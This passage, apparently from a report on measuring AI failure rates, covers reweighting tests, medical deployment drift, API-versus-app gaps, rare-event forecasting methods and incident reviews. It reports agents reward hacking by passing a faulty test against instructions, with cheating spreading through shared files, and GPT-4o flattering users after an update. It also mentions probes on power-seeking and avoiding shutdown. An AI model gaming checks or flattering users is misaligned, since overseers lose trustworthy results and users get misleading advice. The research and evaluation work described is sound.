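For the original mix, the effective sample size is 3,000² ÷ 7,378, or about 1,220. If none of the 3,000 tests had failed, the rule of three would therefore give an upper bound on the failure rate of about 0.25% instead of 0.1%. The later mix is closer to the equal numbers in the test, so its effective sample size is higher, at about 1,770.

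The formula is a rough guide because it uses only the weights. With the failure rates in this example, the weighted estimate would be about as precise as one from 4,900 tests drawn at random from the original mix, because the extra tests went to the classes that fail most. But a developer can't assume that before knowing the failure rates.

Very large weights are a warning sign. If the developer had drawn all 3,000 tests in proportion to the original mix, each of the three high-stakes tests would have had a weight of 10 under the later mix. One failure among them would have added 0.33 percentage points to the estimate, which is more than the system's true failure rate.

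### Inputs that no test contained

Reweighting can't help with a kind of input that was missing from the test. The test has no results for that kind of input, and calculating its weight would require dividing by its probability in the test, which is zero.

Suppose 2% of later uses are of an untested kind, and the model still fails on 0.207% of the rest. The overall failure rate could be anywhere from 0.203%, if the model never fails on the untested uses, to 2.2%, if it always does. The effective sample size doesn't reflect this uncertainty, because it depends only on the tests that were run. To claim a failure rate below 0.1%, the developer would need untested uses to make up less than 0.1% of traffic, or some other reason to think the model handles them well.

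New tools often create uses that testing didn't cover. An agent without email access can't email a private file to the wrong person, however many tasks the testers give it. Once a customer connects it to an email account, that failure becomes possible, and earlier test results don't measure how likely it is.

Tests of one class of requests can also leave out part of that class. Suppose a model fails 0.01% of the time in everyday tests, all of which are single questions. If 10% of everyday use consists of long sessions in which the model fails 1% of the time, the everyday failure rate would be 0.109%, about 11 times the test rate. This would happen even if the developer had counted the everyday requests correctly and given them the right weight.

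### Questions from real people

Experts who write test questions tend to include everything the model needs to know, but real users often leave some of it out. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured the difference with ten medical scenarios and three language models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. When given the full text of a scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average.

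The researchers then recruited 1,298 people in Britain to respond to the scenarios as if they were at home with the symptoms. Some used one of the models, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. The models named a relevant condition in only about 69% of their conversations. The people using them named one in their final answers in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group.

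The loss came partly from the inputs and partly from what people did with the answers. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out necessary information. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, but only 34% of these were correct, and users did little better when choosing among them.

When a language model played the patients in place of real people, the results were better but only weakly correlated with those from real people. A developer who tested only with simulated users could have overestimated how well the system would work with real ones.

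These models are old, and the participants weren't actually ill, so the exact figures may not apply to current systems. But even a much better model can't use a symptom that nobody mentions unless it asks about it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also cites a study of more than 300,000 real medical interactions, in which models with strong benchmark scores gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers.

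### Medical systems before and after release

Hospitals have compared the same AI system on old records and in live use. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to check cancer patients' notes for six side effects of immunotherapy. The researchers tested it on 263 old notes that experts had labelled, then ran it silently for three months on 884 new ones.

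Gallifant and colleagues scored the system with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a system misses real cases or raises false alarms. The score for current side effects fell from 0.92 on the old notes to 0.72 on the new ones, and the score for past side effects fell from 0.91 to 0.79. They attribute the drop to changes in how staff wrote notes and in the mix of cases.

The live scores combine three kinds of label: whether there was a side effect, whether the treatment caused it, and how certain the doctor was. Scores on the old notes were at least 0.91 for each kind, so combining them probably doesn't explain the drop. The old scores may be slightly too high, though, because the researchers compared many models and designs on those same notes and reported the best results.

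F1 can also fall just because real cases become rarer. Suppose a system catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 3% of the other notes. Its F1 is 0.91 if 30% of notes contain a real case, but 0.73 if only 5% do, because false alarms then make up a larger share of what it flags. To tell whether the system has become worse at reading notes, a developer should therefore compare the share of real cases it misses and the share of other notes it wrongly flags in testing and in use.

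The inputs to a medical AI system can shift because of changes in office routines as well as changes in patients. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems that one large healthcare organisation left unchanged throughout the study. In all four, the predicted risks became less accurate, often before the systems got noticeably worse at ranking patients by risk. The decline was more strongly associated with changes in which data were available and when than with changes in the patients. Comparing the ages and illnesses of patients in the test with those of later patients could therefore miss an important cause.

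*From prediction to practice* describes a program that predicts which patients will miss an MRI scan. Its most useful predictor was a missing reason for the appointment in the record. The reason was missing for about 13–15% of appointments between 2015 and 2019, but only 5–6% a few years later. In a 13-month live trial, the chance that the program ranked a missed appointment above a kept one (its AUC) was 61%, down from 65% in validation.

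Some AI systems perform very well in large-scale use. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) checked a random sample of 4,537 patients from more than 600,000 whose eyes an AI system had screened for diabetic damage. The system caught 97.0% of severe cases and correctly cleared 96.4% of the other patients.

A system's cut-off for flagging patients may be wrong for a new setting even when the system ranks patients as well as before. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the AUC, which measures this ranking, was 0.98 in the earlier test and in live use. But at two screening services, the system initially flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women for recall, while the first human reader flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks, the researchers changed the cut-off, and the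 system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

### A different system around the same model

Researchers usually test a language model through its API, the interface for programmers. Most people instead use a website or app, where the company may add a system prompt, filters and other software. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts through the API and the chatbot interface to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

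On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in the app. If a model got 5% of answers wrong through the API, a gap of that size would mean about two-thirds more errors in the app. The largest gap was 28.4 points, for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a test of whether a model sides with whoever is telling the story.

Wang and colleagues tried to make the API behave like the app by adding publicly circulating system prompts. Across the five models they tried, the average gap, counting differences in either direction, only fell from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing other settings didn't reliably close it either. The companies don't disclose exactly which model the app uses, so some of the gap may come from different models. Whatever the cause, outside testers need to test the app directly to learn how it behaves.

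The app can also be safer than the API. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, gave fewer harmful responses with the claude.ai system prompt than without it. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored chatbots on how far they validated pseudo-science, with higher scores for more permissive answers. In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast scored about 75 through the API and 72 on the website. Three months later, 13 of 15 attempts on the website scored zero, but testing only the API would not have shown the change because the score there was still 75.

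A similar question arose about the election study. Gardner reports that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in an October sample were wrong or outdated, including one in three of Claude's answers. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (November 2026), Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web interface. If so, missing safeguards explain few of the errors, but confirming this would require separate error rates for the two interfaces.

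### Other AI agents

Testing agents one at a time can miss failures that spread between them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded.

The agents worked on programming problems in which one automatic test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions forbade writing code to satisfy particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test, for example by making its program return the wrong answer for that one input.

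Some agents worked alone, while others could open a file containing their teammates' earlier code. Software usually labelled this code as accepted if it passed the tests and rejected if it didn't. Most experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna, with these results:

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 94% |
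| A teammate's cheat, accepted and then reversed after an audit | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat, nearly always rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |

A test of single agents would have measured a cheating rate of 7%. That figure would not predict how often agents cheat once the shared file contains an accepted cheat, because the failure rate then depends on earlier failures. If 10% of agents could see an accepted cheat and the rest saw only honest work, about 13% of all agents would cheat, and any of their cheats that were accepted could then influence others.

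The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but a third of the agents who saw the cheats still cheated. Rejecting bad work may therefore not prevent further failures if other agents can still read it. Vaid suggests testing whether removing the rejected work would help.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each network with one planted cheater. Each agent could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When planted honest agents posted warnings, 12% of agents were cheating after the three rounds.

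Cheating didn't always spread. On the second problem in the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat. Every task involved programming with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results are much better evidence that cheating can spread than of how often it would start in ordinary work.

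### Models that learn or remember after release

Conversations with users don't change the weights of most language models, so the developer can test the same weights that people will use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (January 2026) contrasts this with *continual learning*, in which a model's weights keep changing while people use it. The paper described continual learning at scale as still a long way off for the leading models.

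A chatbot can remember earlier conversations even if its weights are frozen, because software can store text and add it to the model's input later. The weights are still the ones the developer tested, but the inputs may differ from those in the test. Results from testing with an empty memory may not apply to someone who has used the chatbot for six months. Testing with realistic stored memories would help, and the developer can delete any memory that causes failures.

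Of Vaid's agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty shared file, compared with 32% of those that had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39% if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had not. The notes therefore carried over much less of the cheating than the full conversation did, although a more detailed memory might carry over more.

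If a system keeps learning after it is tested, its test results can go out of date even if the inputs stay the same. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines a coding assistant that learns from users' reactions. Some users, many with legitimate reasons, object when it refuses a request, so it gradually learns to refuse less often. Learning new skills could also overwrite some of its safety training, because the same weights hold both.

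One proposed remedy is to limit how far a model may drift from the version the developer tested, and to retest it if it drifts further. In principle, this can limit how much the failure rate rises. If the new version's answers differ from the tested version's in at most a share δ of uses, its failure rate can be at most δ higher, because any additional failure must come from an answer that changed.

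Even if each daily update changed at most 0.01% of answers, the failure rate could rise by as much as 0.3 percentage points in 30 days. By the rule of three, the developer would need about 30,000 comparisons without a difference to support the 0.01% limit for just one update. The comparisons would also have to use current requests, since an update might change the answers to new requests but not to last month's.

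## Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

If a model gets through 1,000 test inputs without a failure, the rule of three puts its failure rate below about 0.3%. At a billion uses a day, that still allows up to about 3 million daily failures. The developer can learn more from the same inputs by measuring how close each one came to causing a failure, then estimating how bad the worst of 100,000 or a million inputs might be.

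### Trying the same input many times

A language model's output is partly random, so each input has an *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model produces a given failure in response to it. A single run shows only whether the failure occurred that time, so developers need many runs to estimate the probability. If the failure occurs in 12 of 10,000 runs, the input's elicitation probability is about 0.12%.

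Two models with the same failure rate can have very different elicitation probabilities. Suppose one model fails 1% of the time on each of 1,000 inputs, while another always fails on ten of them and never on the rest. Trying each input once would reveal about ten failures in either model. But with the first model, anyone who repeats a request 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one failure. With the second, the developer can look for what the ten failing inputs have in common.

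With a fixed number of tries, a developer who wants only the average failure rate should test a new input each time instead of repeating inputs. Repeats are useful because they show how the risk of failure varies across inputs.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a single try can miss. The study tested five models with downloadable weights on 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get past the safeguards. A judge model decided which responses were harmful.

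| Model | Requests with a harmful response on one try | Requests with at least one in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase may have other causes. The models always chose the most likely next word for the single try but sampled randomly for the 10,000 tries. The judge's mistakes also add up over many tries. If it wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful response even if the model never gave one. The count of requests with at least one failure is therefore less reliable than an estimate of how often each request fails.

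Testing a model only once per question can hide unreliability on ordinary questions too. A model with a 97% chance of answering each of a set of easy questions correctly would score about 97% if it tried each question once. It would score only about 86% if it had to answer a question correctly five times in a row to get credit.

### From near misses to a forecast

Jones and colleagues use the elicitation probabilities of a small set of inputs to forecast the highest probabilities in a much larger set. They assume that both sets come from the same source and differ only in size.

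The tester begins by measuring the elicitation probability p of each input and converting it into a score (all logarithms here are natural unless marked otherwise):

ψ = −log(−log p)

A higher probability gives a higher score, and every score converts back to a probability between 0 and 1.

Next, the tester looks at how quickly high scores become rare. Let S(ψ) be the share of inputs that score above ψ. For high enough scores, the method assumes that the logarithm of this share follows a straight line:

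log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative because fewer inputs reach the higher scores. Jones and colleagues fit the line by least squares to the ten highest scores, which are the top 1% in a test of 1,000 inputs.

To extrapolate, let Q(n) be the score that one input in n exceeds. The share above it is 1/n, which gives

−log n = aQ(n) + b

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

The forecast probability is exp(−exp(−Q(n))). (The paper prints the formula for Q(n) with −b instead of +b, which doesn't follow from the previous line.)

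Suppose 1 in 100 inputs has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and 1 in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. These two points give a line with a ≈ −5.68 and b ≈ −19.52, though a real fit would use the ten highest scores.

| Position of the input | Elicitation probability | −log₁₀ p | Score ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 (measured) | 0.0001% | 6 | −2.63 |
| Top 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 0.01% | 4 | −2.22 |
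| Top 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 0.22% | 2.67 | −1.81 |
| Top 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% | 1.78 | −1.41 |

The third column shows a quick way to do the calculation. Each time the number of inputs grows tenfold, −log₁₀ p shrinks by the same proportion, in this case a third. If it instead fell by 2 each time, it would go from 6 to 4, 2 and 0. The forecast for the top 1 in 100,000 would then be 100%, and forecasts for larger sets would exceed 100%. The misprinted formula would give 99.6% for the top 1 in 100,000 instead of 1.7%.

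The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in big samples. For many distributions, the distribution of the largest value approaches one of three standard forms as the sample grows. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, gives a straight line on this plot. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel form by analogy with the regular way language models improve with more training. This makes the line a reasonable guess, but forecasters still have to check the fit for each kind of failure.

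Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three measures of risk:

- *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among n inputs. In the example, the forecast for 100,000 inputs is 1.7%. The actual highest value depends on which inputs arrive, and there is about a 63% chance that at least one exceeds the forecast level.
- *Behaviour frequency* is the share of inputs whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 1%, the line in the example gives about one input in 51,000.
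- *Aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure if the model answers each of n inputs once, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). For 100,000 inputs in the example, it is roughly 12% to 21%, depending on how often the inputs outside the top 1% fail.

In this example, the aggregate risk is much higher than the risk from the worst single query, because thousands of small probabilities add up. Blocking that query would barely reduce the aggregate risk.

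### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested their method mostly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two base models behind them, all now old. The failures were disclosures of dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological topics. Another model wrote 100,000 inputs for each topic, so the researchers could forecast from a few hundred and check the forecast against tens of thousands of others.

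The straight-line forecasts of worst-query risk were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If the 1.7 average and the 72% figure cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

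More test inputs helped. With 900 inputs, 86% of forecasts for a set of 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release a model that isn't ready. The straight-line method underestimated worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. The bell curve did especially badly on behaviour frequency, where it was off by a factor of thousands on average, compared with about six for the straight line. Most inputs score far below the worst ones, so a curve fitted to all of them can describe typical inputs well and still be wrong about the extremes.

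Averaging many forecasts of how often a behaviour occurs halved the error on a logarithmic scale. But the researchers drew those forecasts from 1,000 random test sets, which together needed far more inputs than a single test. A developer with that many inputs could run a larger test instead.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence, which a program can read from the model's word probabilities. This takes little compute, but a model can give the same dangerous information in many wordings. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled Claude 3.5 Haiku 100 to 500 times on each input and searched the responses for a key term. When no test input failed more than half the time but some later input did, the forecast correctly predicted a failure rate above one half in 75% of cases.

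The method also worked on inputs that weren't meant to cause harm. The researchers wrote roughly 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest chance of a bad answer were off by five percentage points on average, compared with 12 for forecasts using the bell curve. But a model's choice between two written answers may not match what it would do as an agent.

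These experiments extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, whereas going from 1,000 test inputs to a billion real ones would take six. Small measurement errors can also change the forecast substantially. In the worked example, if the top 1 in 1,000 had a probability of 3 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for the top 1 in 100,000 would fall from 1.7% to 0.27%. If it were 3 in 10,000, the forecast would rise to 6.1%. A developer should therefore repeat the forecast with different samples of inputs and report the range.

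### Sampling from a model that fails more often

To use this method for general failures instead of exact sentences, a developer has to measure very small elicitation probabilities. Repeated sampling is slow because measuring a probability of one in a million to within about 10% takes around 100 million tries on a single input.

*Importance sampling* reduces the number of tries by using an altered model that fails more often. The tester gives each failure a weight to correct for the alteration:

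weight = probability of the response under the original model ÷ its probability under the altered model

The estimated elicitation probability is the sum of the failures' weights divided by the total number of samples. This works like reweighting old test results for a new mix of uses, except that the weights apply to responses.

Suppose a model fails on one try in 10,000, and the altered version fails on one in five. If the alteration makes every failing response 2,000 times as likely, each failure has a weight of 1/2,000, or 0.0005. Sampling the altered version 500 times would produce about 100 failures, giving an estimated failure rate for the original model of 100 × 0.0005 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. Sampling the original model 500 times would most likely produce no failures.

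The method becomes unreliable if the altered model rarely produces some types of failure. Suppose the original model's failures are split evenly between two types, and the altered model produces the first type in one of every five samples but the second in only one of every 100,000. In a run of 500 samples, there is a 99.5% chance of missing the second type, which makes the estimate about half the true value. In the other 0.5% of runs, a single failure of the second type has a weight of 5 and makes the estimate about 100 times too high. Almost every run therefore gives an estimate that is too low, even though the estimates are correct on average.

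Long responses make this harder, because the weight multiplies together one ratio for each word. If the two models' probabilities differed by 1% in the same direction at each of 1,000 words, the weight would change by a factor of about 21,000.

Angell and colleagues create the altered model by steering the original model's activations towards harmful responses. To keep the weights from varying too much, they can blend the altered model's word probabilities with the original's, or switch back to the original after the first few words. They choose the settings by searching on 10% of the requests, then use those settings for all the requests.

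This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to get similar results. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts in response to harmless questions. At 500 samples per input, a forecast based on 1,000 inputs would need 500,000 responses instead of perhaps 10 million.

Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with ordinary runs of 10,000 samples, and most agreed closely. But they left out requests for which the failure never appeared in the run, and a failure with a probability of one in 10,000 has about a 37% chance of never appearing. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about the accuracy of estimates for much rarer failures.

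Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, report errors for the same method, although they were comparing it with their own. On Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per run, the method's average estimates were 31% too low for disinformation, 44% too low for harassment and 129% too high for illegal goods. These failures had probabilities between 0.25% and 3.8%, so they weren't especially rare. Each average covers only five runs, and a single run could be further off.

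### Other methods and the access they need

Researchers proposed several other methods in 2026. A developer can use any of them because it has full access to its own model, but an outside tester often can't see the weights or activations.

| Method | How it finds rare failures | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling with steering | Samples from a steered model and reweights | Weights, plus examples of good and bad responses |
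| Iterative unalignment | Trains a copy to fail more often and reweights | Weights, plus a training signal linked to the failure |
| Weighted ensembles | Copies unfinished responses that look likely to fail | Activations, plus a score for how bad a response is |
| Multilevel splitting | Moves towards failure in stages, using simulated activations | Activations and the output layer, plus a model of typical activations |
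| Black-box tail estimation | Moves towards failure in stages, using generated prompts | Prompts and responses, plus a graded measure of severity |

**Iterative unalignment** reached the rarest events that the researchers could check against reliable reference values. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of the model to produce a chosen event more often, while penalising it for moving too far from the original. They tested this on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2, mostly by estimating the chance that a particular word or word fragment would appear in a short text. They chose these events because the model's own word probabilities give an accurate reference value, even when the event's probability is one in a billion.

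The method was tested on texts of 50 tokens (words or word fragments), for events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million. It needed about 1,100 samples to estimate these probabilities to within a factor of ten in 95% of runs, while ordinary sampling would have needed about 92 million. Even including training, the method used about 950 times less compute than ordinary sampling would have.

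The method reduced compute much less for more complicated events. For three words appearing in any order, with a probability of about one in 270,000, it used only 11 times less compute than ordinary sampling. For a fairly common event, with a probability of 0.26%, it used about 59 times more compute than ordinary sampling because of the training it required.

The training signal has to cover every important way of failing. Suppose a developer wants to know how often an agent destroys a customer's data, and trains the copy to issue delete commands. The copy may then rarely destroy data by overwriting it, and the estimate will usually leave out most of the risk from overwriting. Yang and colleagues warn that the weights can look stable even when the samples have missed an important way of failing, so stable weights don't rule this out.

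**Weighted ensembles** leave the model unchanged. The tester generates many responses at once and pauses them at intervals to copy the unfinished responses that look most likely to fail, drop some of the others, and adjust the responses' weights to keep the total the same. For example, 100 unfinished responses might each start with a weight of 0.01. If one looks dangerous, the tester could split it into 50 copies weighted 0.0002 each and keep 50 of the others, weighted 0.0198 each. If ten of the copies end in failure, they add 0.002 to the estimated failure probability.

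Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is correct on average however the tester groups the responses, but poor grouping can make it very imprecise. In one experiment, a small story-writing model had about a one in 80,000 chance of producing a toxic story. Grouping unfinished stories by the model's activations, and later by how toxic they already were, made the method about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. Grouping them only by toxicity made it less than half as efficient, probably because the first few words of a story seldom show whether it will become toxic.

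The best versions had average errors of only 1% to 4% in that experiment, but the reference value came from about 13 toxic stories in a million samples. That value could easily be off by a quarter, so the experiment can't show that the method is accurate to within a few percent. Individual runs also varied widely, with a standard deviation larger than the average estimate.

Testers who use weighted ensembles can reuse their samples if the definition of failure becomes broader. When Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for calling a story toxic, the best estimates from the ensembles' old samples were within about 2% of the new reference value. Estimates from the steering method's old samples were 58% too low, because that method had concentrated on the original kind of failure.

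**Multilevel splitting** replaces one very rare event with a series of more common ones. If one case in ten reaches the first level, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on, the chance of reaching the ninth level is one in a billion. At each level, testers discard the cases that fell short and generate new ones similar to those that reached it, so they don't need to generate a billion cases.

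*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies this to inputs that make a chosen word the model's most likely next word. The method searches through simulated activations rather than text, and its estimates can be biased if the simulated activations don't match those that real inputs produce. The paper tests only models with one, two or four layers, which are far smaller than commercial ones.

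Whether the new method did better than an earlier one depended on how much underestimates counted relative to overestimates. The earlier method tended to overestimate probabilities. When both kinds of error counted about equally, the new method did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and about the same on the two-layer one. When underestimates counted much more, the earlier method could do better. A developer looking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer a method that tends to overestimate, as long as it doesn't produce too many false alarms.

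**Black-box tail estimation** also works in stages, but the tester only needs to send prompts and read the responses. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used a smaller model's vocabulary to turn random numbers into 40-token prompts, then looked for prompts that produced more and more extreme responses. They estimated that GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, would generate at least 20,000 tokens for 1.3% of these prompts. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high setting, they used 3,700 evaluations to estimate that about one prompt in 3,000 would do so.

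These estimates don't measure failure rates in ordinary use, because few people send prompts built from random numbers. Changing the smaller model that supplied the vocabulary could change the estimate by up to two orders of magnitude. For one of Nvidia's Nemotron models, the estimate was 54.5% with its own vocabulary but 0.93% with another model's. Eshra and colleagues therefore recommend the method for comparing models on the same set of prompts.

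The method also needs a failure that comes in degrees, so that the tester can tell which responses come closer to it. Length is easy to measure this way. Measuring closeness to failure would be much harder for an agent that either sends a private file to the wrong person or doesn't.

### What these methods can't reach

All of these methods require someone to define the failure in advance. If the judge checks only for dangerous chemistry, even a perfect forecast won't cover the risk that an agent deletes backups. Li and colleagues' method partly addresses this problem by estimating the chance of meeting a new kind of failure, but it can't predict what that failure will be. A developer who keeps the sampled responses can search them again with a new definition, but won't find a failure that never appeared among them.

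The forecasts also apply only to the kinds of input in the test set, even if the line fits those inputs perfectly. Reweighted test results have the same limit.

Small changes in the wording of a request can greatly change the chance of a harmful response. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get past any safeguards. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated chance of a harmful response rose from about one in 8 million for the original wording to 28% for the worst rewording. The first figure is too small to check by ordinary sampling, so a developer who tested only the original wording would have missed a failure that a few tries of the worst rewording would reveal.

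Angell and colleagues then used a random 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst results among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But with 25 versions of each request, nearly every request would have had versions in both groups, so the result is good evidence that the method can predict the effect of new wordings but weaker evidence that it works for new requests.

Their experiments also covered only single exchanges with models that don't reason before answering. To apply the method to a long conversation, a tester would need a realistic model of what the user says next, since each response affects the following input. For an agent, the tester would also need to model its tools and files realistically. A developer can get more realistic inputs by replaying real conversations, but these alone contain too few examples to measure the rarest failures.

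## Cases in which AI failures passed pre-release checks

A forecast of rare failures covers only the kinds of failure someone has defined, and only under the conditions of the test. OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of several failures that got past their checks, with enough detail to work out why.

### An update that flattered users

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more *sycophantic*, or too agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

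OpenAI had tested the update with sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, and had run safety tests. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The model generally did well on the test questions, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the update.

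None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, but a sycophantic model could harm the person it was talking to. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. Among other changes, the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI uses the same kind of rating to judge its A/B tests. The company acknowledges that these ratings can favour agreeable answers. Testing with ten times as many users would have measured more precisely how much people liked the update, and OpenAI would have been even more confident in it.

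Some of the staff who tried the model said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the good test results, and later called this the wrong decision. But the warning was vague, since the testers hadn't named sycophancy as the problem and some were more concerned about tone and style. To judge how much weight such a warning deserves, we'd also need to know how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine.

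The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI didn't say how many people had used the update, but its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's total at 500 million users a week. If only a tenth of them used the update, it reached 50 million people.

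The main cause was that nobody measured this failure, and overruling the warning removed the last chance to catch it before release. A change in use also contributed, because people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test results are good.

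### Claude gets worse without a new model

In August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude complained that its answers had got worse. Three faults in the systems that run the model caused the decline, and The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* summarises them. One sent some requests to the wrong servers, another put odd characters or broken code into answers, and the third made the system choose lower-quality responses too often.

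The longest-lasting fault began on 5 August. At first it affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, a share that later reached 16%, according to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). The company's notice, which Willison (2025) quotes in *Anthropic status*, dates the increase to 29 August and the end of the fault to 4 September. A second fault affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September.

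Users noticed the problems first, but InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) explains that their reports initially looked like normal variation. Anthropic started to investigate only in late August, about three weeks after the first complaints, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public log of the incident, shows that the company had countermeasures in place for all three faults by 12 September.

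A fault that affects 0.8% of requests barely changes an average score. If a model normally gets 80% of test questions right and the fault lowers this to 60% on affected requests, the overall score falls by only 0.16 percentage points. To make that drop twice its standard error, Anthropic would need about 500,000 test questions before the fault appeared and another 500,000 afterwards. If the fault affected 16% of requests, about 1,250 questions each time would be enough.

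The main cause was a change in conditions. The server faults appeared months after the pre-release tests, so Anthropic could have found them only by continuing to test the system its customers were using.

Seven months later, users complained again, this time about Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

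| Change | In effect (2026) | What checks before release showed |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly worse results, much shorter waits |
| Deleting old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | No problem |
| An instruction to write shorter answers | 16 to 20 April | No problem |

Anthropic's tests had correctly predicted the effect of the first change, but the company had expected users to accept slightly worse answers in return for speed, and users told it they wouldn't.

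The second change contained a bug. After a session had been idle for an hour, the software was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, but it did so at every later turn. The agent kept working without a record of why it had taken its earlier actions. Human reviewers, automatic code review and several kinds of software test all missed the bug. A tester who always starts a new session will never trigger a bug like this, however many sessions they run.

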